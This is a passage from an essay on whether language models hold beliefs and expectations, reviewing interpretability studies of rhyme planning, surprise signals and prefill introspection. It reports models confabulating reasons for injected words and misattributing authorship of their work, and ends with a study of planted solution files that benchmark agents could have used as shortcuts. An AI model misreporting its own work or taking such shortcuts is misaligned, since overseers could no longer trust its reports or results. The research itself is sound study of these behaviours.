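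Each model answered 16 questions about every case. Three asked in different forms how likely the claim was. The other thirteen asked for a decision, and twelve of these came in matched sets. With a patient, for example, one prompt told the model to recommend screening if the probability of disease was at least 20%. A second said that missing a sick patient would cost four times as much as screening a healthy one. A third offered a bet that gained 4 points if the patient was ill and lost 1 point if not. For someone with a degree of belief p, the average gain from the bet is

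4p − (1 − p)

which is positive when p is above 0.2. An agent who simply maximises the average result should therefore switch from no to yes at the same degree of belief in all three.

A single number could predict anything if the researchers were free to decode it however they liked, so they allowed only simple relationships. For each decision they fitted

log-odds of saying yes = α + β × log-odds of z

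where z is the inferred degree of belief and β must be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Suppose a model's switching point is 0.2. If β is 3, it will say yes 83% of the time when z is 0.3 and 8% of the time when z is 0.1. If β is only 0.3, the figures are 54% and 44%, and knowing z hardly helps. (These values of β are made up for illustration.) The researchers fitted the formulas on some cases. On new cases they inferred z from one group of answers, such as the three judgments of likelihood, and used it to predict the others.

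This worked well for the most capable of the nine models. For those models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time, and accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. With the strongest models, Smolin and Wilder could also fit the formulas on two kinds of problem and predict decisions in the third, or fit them without any of the bets and then predict the bets. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves did not detectably improve the results.

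In the best models, the probability stated in answer to one direct question had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision worded differently. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models the researchers compared on this point, showed hardly any of this effect.

In a further test, two of the models first reasoned about a case in words, without giving a number. The researchers then sampled several probabilities from each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So a belief in this sense depends partly on the model's weights and partly on the particular conversation, and it can change while the model is producing text, without new outside information.

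The study is good evidence that a system can behave as if it had fairly stable degrees of belief without finding out whether it was right. It is less direct evidence about expectation, because the kidney disease and the werewolf's identity were already facts, and the social scientists had already run their experiments. Each of the sixteen questions also concerns a single yes-or-no matter, and each prompt included an instruction to reason before answering, which may have encouraged the model to work out a probability and then apply the rule it was given.

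Even a simple spreadsheet could show this kind of coherence. If it calculated the risk of kidney disease from a patient's age and blood pressure and compared the result with whatever threshold you typed in, its answers would fit Smolin and Wilder's formula almost perfectly. Few people would say that it believed the patient was ill. An interpretivist can reply that the spreadsheet would be useless at Werewolf, and that breadth is part of what makes it worthwhile to speak of belief. Dennett was willing to credit even a thermostat with something like very simple beliefs. But anyone who already thinks that a spreadsheet believes nothing may see a system with more breadth as just many spreadsheets combined. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

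Russell discussed a version of this problem. He wrote that we could say a river desires the sea, because its water keeps moving until it gets there or can go no further. We don't say so because the laws of physics explain the water's movement, and if we knew more about animals we might stop attributing desires to them too. This test is hard to apply to a language model. Its developers can list every multiplication it performs, but nobody could work out in their head from that list whether the model will recommend screening a 70-year-old man. An observer can often predict the recommendation from a single number, which is a good reason to talk about the model's beliefs. Whether it is also a reason to say that the model expects something depends on whether expecting is only a pattern in what a system does or also something that happens inside it before it answers.

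## Whether models prepare for words that have not yet come

A language model outputs probabilities for one token at a time, but its activations may also contain information about later tokens. If that information affects what the model does before it reaches those tokens, the model meets two of the four criteria for expectation, namely content and preparation. Researchers can test this fairly directly because they can record and change any activation in a network.

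### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers look for information about later tokens using probes like those Herrmann and Levinstein use to look for beliefs. They record a model's activations at one position in many texts and train a probe to predict from them which token came, say, eight places later. If the probe predicts well on new texts, the activations contain information about the later token.

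The model may not use that information, though. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many of the coming numbers from its activations, but counting in twos takes no planning. Such activations would be like the low pressure in Brette's example, which lets a meteorologist predict rain without itself predicting anything.

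To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change its activations and let it continue writing. Patching replaces the activations at one position with those from a different text. Steering adds a pattern of activation associated with some word or sound, and ablation removes one. If replacing a pattern for "rabbit" with one for "green" at some position makes a line of verse end in "green", the activations at that position help determine a word several tokens away.

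Hanna and Ameisen think planning requires more than this. They require both forward planning, in which a state causes the model to produce a particular later token, and backward planning, in which the same state causes the model to write words that lead up to that token. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". A pattern for "Austin" may already be active at "Texas", and the later "Austin" may depend on it. But the pattern probably doesn't affect "is", which is predictable without knowing the capital. Backward planning is better evidence of preparation, because the pattern for a later word affects the words before it.

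### Useful later, or useful now as well

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the coming text they could recover from the activations at a single token in GPT-J-6B, a model with six billion weights. At some layers (the successive stages in which a network processes each token), they could match the model's predictions of later tokens with more than 48% accuracy.

Training on the next token can also lead a model to compute information about later ones, because attention lets the computation at one position use activations from earlier positions. When a model predicts the last word of "The cat sat on the sofa", it can use what it computed at "cat". In training, backpropagation carries the error at "sofa" back along the same route, which changes how the network processes "cat" and can make the activations there more useful for predicting later words.

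Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for look-ahead. In pre-caching, the model computes information because it is likely to help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. On the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and that information happens to help later too. Look-ahead alone therefore doesn't show that a model prepares for later words.

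"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" distinguishes pre-caching, in which a model computes information because later predictions will need it, from the reuse of information computed for the current prediction. The study trained some networks "myopically", blocking the route that carries errors back from later positions. A myopic network can still use its earlier activations, but training never adjusts them to improve later predictions. If an ordinary network does much better than a myopic one, pre-caching must have helped.

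Wu and colleagues first tried this on an artificial task that rewards preparation. At each step, a small network receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, the right answer is x. If it is on, the right answer is

sin(10 × x₁) + sin(10 × x₂) + … + sin(10 × x₁₀)

where x₁ to x₁₀ are the ten previous numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a network with only two layers. It is much easier to compute one sine at every step and store it, although that sine never helps with the answer at the same step.

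The ordinary networks learned to do this. With the switch always on, their loss was 0.0074, while the myopic networks' loss was 1.26, no better than always answering zero. With the switch on only 1% of the time, the loss was 0.096 for the ordinary networks and 1.10 for the myopic ones. In that case, a given sine has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed, and the ordinary networks computed it anyway. So training on immediate answers can produce preparation, even for something that usually doesn't happen.

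With ordinary language, Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and they think breadcrumbs explain most of its look-ahead. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for Google's Gemma 2. The researchers trained a simple probe to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, then compared how much the probe relied on each feature (a recognisable pattern in the activations) with how strongly that feature was pre-cached. The correlation was negative, so more strongly pre-cached features tended to contribute less to look-ahead.

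These are averages over ordinary text, where planning may seldom be useful. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the range of look-ahead depends on the task. In models trained on strings from an artificial grammar, the computation before an output was informative mainly about the next few tokens, but in models trained to find paths, it remained informative about tokens much further ahead. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar contrast between tasks within the same language models. For general text, their probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than a guess from word frequencies. When the models were about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, a probe could predict the rhyming word far better, though it was also an average of eight tokens away.

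### A planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Rhyme is a convenient test because a poet who ignores it until the last word may find that no rhyming word fits the sentence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, handles this problem. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

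Individual units in a network usually respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. So the researchers trained a replacement for part of the network, built from 30 million features that are mostly inactive and often correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a rhyming sound. They traced which features contributed to "rabbit" in this replacement, then checked the result by altering the same features in the original model.

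Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token between the two lines, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated them. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

The "rabbit" features also affected the earlier words in the line. They promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like" in "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different kind of sentence, ending in "a powerful habit". In another test, they suppressed the features for both "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green", one position at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the newline. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model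 ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a line about moonlight, for example, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is strong evidence of preparation in the cases where the experiments worked. The injections are slightly weaker evidence than they seem, because they show that the model can write towards a word researchers have inserted, but not how often it does so unaided. Suppressing "rabbit" is a better test of what the model was already doing. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools miss some plans. They also say that their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are the successes.

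If a state's content depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it, as it does on Millikan's account, it is reasonable to say that the "rabbit" feature at the newline is about a coming word. The text has not mentioned a rabbit by then, and the feature steers the line towards ending in "rabbit". How the system uses the feature matters because a system can represent a word without expecting it. The "green" feature, for example, is active wherever the word "green" appears, including misspellings, so nothing in the feature itself marks the word as a future one.

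### Other models

Jacopin (2026) points out that nobody outside Anthropic has checked the location result from start to finish, because the model and the replacement features are private. Researchers have instead looked for similar planning in models with public weights, with mixed results.

Hanna and Ameisen first tested whether models plan one word ahead. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an", but only because the next word will be "accountant". They tested 458 such descriptions on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it.

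Inside the models, features for the coming noun were often active before the article. Removing them made models less likely to produce a correct "an", and multiplying them by five made models that had failed much more likely to get it right. Most of this improvement disappeared when Hanna and Ameisen boosted the noun features again while holding the model's other features fixed. This suggests that the noun features acted largely through separate features that select the article, a simple case of backward planning, and not through a chance resemblance between the patterns for "accountant" and "an".

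Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in couplets. They gave the models 985 first lines, and the 14-billion-weight model rhymed about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Features that track the approach of the line's end then directed attention back to the end of the first line and retrieved the rhyming sound. Changing the sound features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time and also altered the words before it. But those words didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words had, so the models showed forward planning but no clear backward planning.

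Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 public models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with a word such as "light", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sing", and added the difference to the activations on a new line. "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Adding the difference at the last word of the first line worked in every model, though less well in a few that already rhymed poorly.

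A change of rhyme doesn't by itself show that the model had a plan. Steering on the last word is a bit like changing the word that the model has to rhyme with, so the rhyme could change even if the model looked back for it only at the last moment. Maar and colleagues therefore also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the ending. If the model had been writing towards a rhyme with "brick", it should still tend to choose "trick" when given only "And stood for years, enduring every". All the models produced the right kind of rhyme more often than chance, so at least some of the time they had chosen earlier words that led towards it.

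This does not necessarily conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's results, because the two groups ran different tests. Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of the line favours the rhyme at all, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a steered line favours its new rhyme more than the original line would have. A model with weak backward planning could pass the first test and fail the second. The two groups agree on question answering. In all 23 of Maar and colleagues' models, steering from "eye" towards "heart" moved the choice of article from "an" towards "a".

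Ma and Rui applied both probes and patching to the same models. In the largest model they tested from each of three families, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the newline. They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. Patching at the newline made Gemma produce the new rhyme in 63% of lines at the best layer (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). It had almost no effect on Qwen and Llama, which produced the new rhyme only when Ma and Rui patched the last word of the first line. Qwen and Llama therefore had the information at the newline but didn't use it there, which a probe alone would not have shown. They may still have planned by using the first line's last word directly as they wrote, so the result is evidence only against a plan at the newline.

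Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the newline plan in four much smaller models and didn't find it. Injecting a word at the newline of Gemma 2 2B made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end was no more likely to change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." Jacopin also replaced all of the same model's activations at the newline with those from a poem that was identical up to that point except for the word to be rhymed. The rhyme changed to the new sound in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The test could have detected an effect in as few as 1.4% of lines.

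Jacopin thinks this limits how far the finding about Claude extends but doesn't refute it. Size seems to matter, but it can't be the only factor, since Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B. Maar and colleagues also found a strong newline effect in Gemma 2 9B. All these models are much less capable than the best ones now available, so the negative results are weak evidence about what larger models do.

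Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pre-training itself may discourage planning. With teacher forcing, a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a" still receives "an" from the training text, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Models that train on their own outputs may learn to plan more because they have to continue from whatever they wrote.

### Properties of a whole reply

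A model might also prepare for something broader than a word. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes could predict the reply's length, its number of reasoning steps, the character a story would introduce, the option the model would choose at the end of a multiple-choice answer, and the answer's confidence and factual consistency. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan their replies.

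Much of this could be information about the question. A request for a full history of Portugal will get a longer answer than a request for its capital, so a probe that detects the kind of request will predict the answer's length well, whether or not the model has already determined it.

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the story experiment with an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama 3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also used, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted the animal fairly well. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the other prompt's animal appeared less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the original animal didn't change.

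The patch didn't change the rest of the prompt, so a model could still have worked out the same animal from the first sentence. If so, the information at the last token had little effect on which animal it named. The stories don't suggest backward planning either. One model wrote that "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", but "small" and "curious" fit many other animals. Until an intervention shows otherwise, the probes for whole replies are stronger evidence of predictable behaviour than of preparation.

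### The model's words and other people's

Almost all of these experiments concern words that the model itself writes, and planning your own words differs from predicting someone else's. Claude's "rabbit" features help cause it to write "rabbit", and a model could have such features without being able to predict what anyone else will write. Sutton regards a model's tokens as actions and denies that the model predicts the response to them, so he could accept every result about rhyme.

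The same features can serve as a plan for the model's own words or as an anticipation of the user's, because a network's activations at any position depend only on the tokens up to that point. If the preceding text were identical, the activations at the newline in the carrot couplet would be the same whether the user or the model went on to write the second line. (In a chat, the markers that show who is speaking would make the two contexts differ.) Maar and colleagues also found signs of backward planning in models that had only been pre-trained, on text that all comes from other authors. Those models must have learned to do this by predicting how other people's lines would continue.

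There is also evidence that models represent the writer. In a 2017 experiment that Andreas describes, Radford and colleagues trained an older kind of network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was pleased. It predicted whether a film review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing it at a high or low value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. Andreas also trained a network on an invented encyclopedia whose authors held different sets of beliefs. By the fifth token of an article, a probe could identify the type of author 98% of the time.

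A reviewer's mood affects much more than the next token, so a state that tracks it is useful for anticipating the rest of the review, but it isn't yet a prediction of a reply. None of the experiments described here tests whether a chatbot that has just asked a question represents the user's likely answer, or whether a model that has just run a search represents what the search will return. Patel points out that a model can say what a user might reply, but this doesn't settle the question, because in that case someone has asked the model for a prediction.

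The same two methods would work here. Suppose a travel chatbot asks a user who has complained about airports whether they would rather fly or take the train. A probe at the end of the question might decode "train", but that could reflect a known preference rather than an expected reply. The experiment would therefore need cases where the two differ, such as a user who loves trains but always answers "whatever you think". If the activations encoded that reply before the user gave it, and changing them altered how the model worded its question, the model would be preparing for the user's reply. This would not show what happens when the user says something else, which Sutton would presumably still want to know.

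Hanna and Ameisen tested how models continue after a wrong word, though the word came from the researchers rather than a user. They gave models sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 2 left. Now there", which should continue "are 3". When they supplied the wrong verb, "is", the smaller models tended to write the right number anyway. Qwen-3 14B and 32B, which are better at preparing the verb, tended to write "1", to agree with "is". These larger models may have detected a conflict with what they had prepared, or they may simply have continued from "is" as they would from any other word.

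## Whether models register that something unexpected has come

A model's output alone can't show whether the model detected a conflict with what it had prepared. Any unexpected word changes the context and therefore the next prediction, whether or not anything in the network marks the word as unexpected.

A model registers a mismatch only if its activations carry information about how far the new token departs from the model's prediction, and that information affects what the model does next.

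### A surprise signal inside the network

Keeping track of surprise would help a network predict text. If a message contains several unlikely words, its author is probably hard to predict, so the network should spread probability more evenly over the possible next tokens.

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a signal. They sorted a model's activations by the surprisal of the token it had just read and averaged them within each group. The averages lay in order along a curve from expected tokens to unexpected ones, so the activations do contain the information. To find out whether the model uses it, they looked at the entropy of the model's next prediction:

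entropy = −(sum of p × ln p over all tokens)

Low entropy means a confident prediction. The earlier probabilities of 0.6 for "mat", 0.3 for "sofa" and 0.1 for "roof" give an entropy of 0.90, while probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give 0.11. A probe could find both the surprise signal and the entropy in the network's activations. Changing the surprise signal changed the entropy of the output, but changing the activation patterns that encoded entropy barely affected the output. The network therefore uses the surprise signal but makes little use of the entropy signal.

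G. and Lindsey think the surprise signal partly explains why post-trained models are much more confident when they continue their own text. For Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. Chat replies and web pages differ in many ways, so the researchers also had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then read each other's answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The pre-trained version of Llama showed no such gap, and models with about two billion weights showed almost none.

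Pre-trained models seem to have a weaker form of the mechanism. The pre-trained Llama becomes increasingly confident as it writes when sampled at a low temperature, which mostly selects likely tokens, and less confident at a high temperature. This is weaker evidence than the intervention, because text sampled at a low temperature also tends to repeat itself, and repetitive text is easy to continue anyway.

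All of this concerns single tokens, but events are usually what surprise readers of a story. The sentence "Her husband opened the door" is surprising only if the husband died earlier in the story. G. and Lindsey report a result slightly closer to this kind of surprise. When a prompt is open-ended, the topic of a post-trained model's reply is usually set before the first token is written. If the researchers start the reply on a different topic, the model's entropy rises, even though the words themselves may be ordinary. A plot twist would be a harder test, since the model would have to detect a conflict with events from many pages earlier.

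A model could produce a surprise signal by comparing a token with its earlier prediction, or by computing from the words themselves that the token is unlikely. For example, after processing "The cat sat on the sarcophagus", a network could detect that "sarcophagus" is unlikely there without using the 0.6 probability it had assigned to "mat". To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter has to keep the words the same and change the model's earlier state.

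### The prefill experiment

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in October 2025) describes an experiment that used prefilling, in which a user writes part of the model's reply. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but prefilled the reply with a randomly chosen word, such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether they had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

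The model's answer shows little by itself, because anyone reading the transcript could see that "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey describes two ways the model could reach that answer. It could infer afterward from the text what it would have said, or it could draw on its internal state from before the word appeared.

To separate these, Lindsey inserted a pattern for "bread" into the model's activations on the sentence before the forced reply. Lindsey obtained the pattern by recording the activations as the model was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracting the average for a hundred other words. The visible text stayed the same, but the model became more likely to accept "bread" as the word it had intended, and it made up reasons for having thought of it. In one case the reason was so strange that the model retreated from its claim, though Lindsey didn't count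 this as disowning the word.

Two controls make the result more convincing. Lindsey used 50 pairs of sentences and forced words, and in some trials inserted the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that the match with the forced word mattered. In others, Lindsey inserted the right pattern after the forced word, while the model was reading the question about it, and this didn't have a similar effect. So the model's answer depends on whether the word fits something in its activations from before the word came. If the model had used only the text, the insertion should have made no difference.

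Lindsey tested nine publicly released Claude models, from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many of the others showed a smaller one. In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest slightly more than halfway through the network's layers. Lindsey presents the size of the effect in charts. The paper's figure of about 20% comes from a different test, in which Lindsey tells a model that a researcher may have inserted a "thought" into its activations and asks whether it detects one. The figure is how often Opus 4.1, with the best settings, detected the insertion and named the concept. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that the released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion.

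The prefill result is good evidence for a comparison with an earlier state, but that state may not have been a prediction. Lindsey inserted the pattern throughout the sentence, which might have made the sentence seem to involve bread. The model could then have worked out afresh what it would have said in reply. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy the sentence correctly, but copying may require only a record of the words. Lindsey accepts that there are many possibilities between consulting the raw text and consulting a finished intention.

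Lindsey also stresses that these abilities usually fail. The mechanism could be shallow and very specialised, perhaps a small circuit that checks whether an output fits the activations before it. The experiments used only one or a few wordings of each prompt, the inserted patterns may carry meanings for a model beyond the intended word, and models don't encounter such insertions in training. The Claude models differ in too many ways to tell why some did better.

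Even so, the experiment weakens the comparison with delusions of control, since these models can sometimes tell that a word in their reply wasn't theirs. "It was an accident" also sounds a little like the recognition Davidson required for surprise, although a model that says this is disowning an act, not admitting a false belief.

G. and Lindsey found that a model's explicit reports of prefilling use a different mechanism from the surprise signal, and that this mechanism operates only immediately before the model gives its verdict. The surprise signal reacts when the token arrives, but the model may not judge the word to be an accident until the user asks about it.

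### Detecting that something is wrong

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that a model can detect an inserted thought without reliably identifying it, a much more limited ability than Lindsey's results might suggest. They repeated the test for inserted thoughts on two large public models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 3.6% to 53.9% of the insertions but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9% of trials. Neither model reported an insertion when there was none.

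Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The models seem to detect that something is unusual and then name whatever common, concrete word is easiest to produce. If they had partial access to the inserted concept, their wrong guesses should resemble it, for example "violin" when the concept was "trumpet".

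Lederman and Mahowald also replaced the model's "Ok." at the start of the conversation with the concept itself, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correctly naming the concept by up to 17.7 percentage points, but raised its detection rate by at most 11.4. Detection and naming therefore seem at least partly separate.

Some of the apparent detection may be a tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, with a strong insertion, in 29% of trials it said it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. But it claimed to detect an inserted thought more often than it said yes to either of these claims, so this tendency doesn't explain the whole effect at such layers.

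These results limit what the prefill experiment can show but don't invalidate it. To disown "bread", a model only has to detect that the word doesn't fit, not name what it had intended to say instead. The effect in Lindsey's experiment depended on the inserted pattern matching the forced word, so the detection must be sensitive to content in some way, even if the model can't report that content.

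*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects inserted thoughts. The researchers found "gate" features that normally promote the answer "No". An insertion activates many earlier features, each providing a little evidence that something is unusual, and together these suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the main gate features to their normal values during an insertion, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. So by default the model denies that anything has happened, and it reports an anomaly only when there is enough evidence to override that default.

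Post-training seems to create most of this mechanism. The pre-trained version of Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In the OLMo models, whose developers publish a copy from each stage of training, accurate detection first appeared when the model learned from pairs of better and worse replies, and training on good replies alone didn't produce it.

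The same default may hide some of what a model registers. When Macar and colleagues removed the pattern of activation that makes Gemma refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. When Lederman and Mahowald's models answered "no", the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an insertion, but later layers brought it back down. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it noticed nothing.

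In all of these tests, researchers created the disturbance inside the network. An unexpected word from a user arrives as ordinary input and may not cause a similar one.

### Whether models can report their own predictions

If a model could say how probable it had found a word, its reports of surprise would be much easier to trust. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 public models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights. They measured each preference in two ways. Suppose a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6 and "sofa" 0.3. Its direct preference for "mat" is

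ln 0.6 − ln 0.3 = 0.69

The researchers then asked the model which of the two words was the better continuation, with "1" standing for "mat" and "2" for "sofa". If it gives "1" a probability of 0.9 and "2" a probability of 0.1, its reported preference is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = 2.20. This doesn't have to equal the preference calculated from its probabilities for the words themselves, but over many examples the two should rise and fall together if the model is reporting its own probabilities.

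Some agreement between a model's reports and its probabilities would occur anyway, because "mat" is a sensible answer that any competent model will tend to prefer. But if a model has special access to its own predictions, its reports should match its own probabilities better than they match a very similar model's probabilities. Song and colleagues tested this using models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

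The researchers found no such advantage for predicting words or judging grammar. In the grammar test, models did well with both methods, but the methods often disagreed about particular sentences. Agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This result supports the earlier doubt about Patel's example of a model that describes what a user might reply. But it doesn't count against the surprise signal, because a network can use a quantity it can't describe. Similarly, people adjust their grip when a cup is lighter than they expected, but few could say what weight they had expected.

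### Reversing a line of reasoning

Patel's other example was a model that abandons a wrong approach to a maths problem. Models that reason in writing often change course after a word like "wait". They have read many texts in which people do the same, so the word alone is weak evidence that a model has registered something unexpected. The evidence would be stronger if models changed course mainly when there was something to correct.

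Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test with preferences instead of mathematics. They asked simple questions, such as whether the model would choose indie or blockbuster games, and kept only those it answered the same way in all seven wordings. If the model reliably chose indie games, they wrote the start of some reasoning in favour of blockbusters, stopped mid-sentence, and let the model continue. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 changed direction with "Actually though, wait" and ended by choosing indie games.

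Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted conclusion in 48.6% of these cases. When then asked whether someone else had written any of its earlier text, it said yes in about 35% of cases, and never did when the text was all its own. A stronger form of questioning raised the 35% to 95%. But changing course and recognising the inserted text often didn't coincide. In 25% of cases, the model abandoned the inserted reasoning and then claimed it as its own, and in 11% it recognised that the reasoning wasn't its own but followed it anyway.

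The researchers also inserted reasoning that favoured the model's usual choice. For every model they tested, the odds of changing course were much higher when the inserted text opposed the model's preference than when it supported it, by a factor of 6.5 to 32.4. So the reversals depend on the content of the reasoning and aren't just a habit of writing "wait". Further tests showed that a conflict with the model's preference mainly affected whether it changed course, while an unfamiliar writing style mainly affected whether it called the text foreign.

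This is good evidence that models can abandon a line of reasoning without outside correction, but it is less clear whether it shows that they register a mistake. A model with a strong preference for indie games may return to them regardless of what it has just read. A preference also has no right answer, so a planted arithmetical error would be a better test. The researchers would also need to plant a correct step in the same place and style, to see whether the model abandoned only the wrong one.

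Wang and colleagues give further reasons to be cautious about what models say about their own text. In longer coding tasks, GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim work as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work. Some of GPT-5.2's messages contained hidden formatting marks, which Opus 4.5 cited as a sign that the text wasn't its own. A model can therefore correctly deny writing a text because it noticed a superficial clue, without comparing the text with what it would have written.

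### Solutions that agents see but don't use

In the prefill experiments, the unexpected text appears in the model's own reply, but Sutton was asking about how the world responds to the model's actions. An AI agent is a model that works on a task by issuing commands and reading the results, so it receives such responses all the time.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions where agents were likely to come across them. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they put a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, a set of everyday jobs such as sending messages, they added a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". They also added a solution file to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Zhipu's GLM-4.7 and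 versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning with extra training.

| Tasks | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

"Used" here includes even opening the file. The most extreme case was gpt-oss-120b on AppWorld, which saw the description in 97.5% of runs but called the command in only 0.5%.

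The agents were able to use a solution. When the instructions told gpt-oss-120b to run the file, it did so in 95% of runs. The agents also didn't seem to suspect a trap. For all the runs in which the agent saw the solution but didn't use it, Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agent's reasoning in the three turns after each sighting. That model found no case in which the agent avoided the solution out of suspicion, and few in which the agent said it would rather do the work itself.

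That leaves two explanations. Either nothing in the model registered the solution as unexpected, or something did but didn't affect the plan. The agents' reasoning mostly supports the first. GLM-4.7 never mentioned the solution in 99.6% of the AppWorld runs where it saw but didn't use it. The researchers' summary is that the reasoning doesn't mention the solution at all, but this is too strong for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench, which mentioned it without acting on it in 44.6% of such runs.

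Mentioning something unexpected isn't necessarily a sign of surprise, though. In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b copied out the list of available apps, including "solution" between "simple_note" and "splitwise", but treated it as one more app and went straight on to find out how to send a text message.

On SWE-bench, agents used the solution in 7.0% of runs when the file was named "SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md", compared with 8.4% when it was named "SOLUTION.sh". On Terminal-Bench, giving the file the ordinary name "README.md" made little difference to how often they used the solution. If surprise led agents to investigate, the more startling name should have made some difference. So either the name didn't surprise them, or surprise plays little part in what they decide to open.

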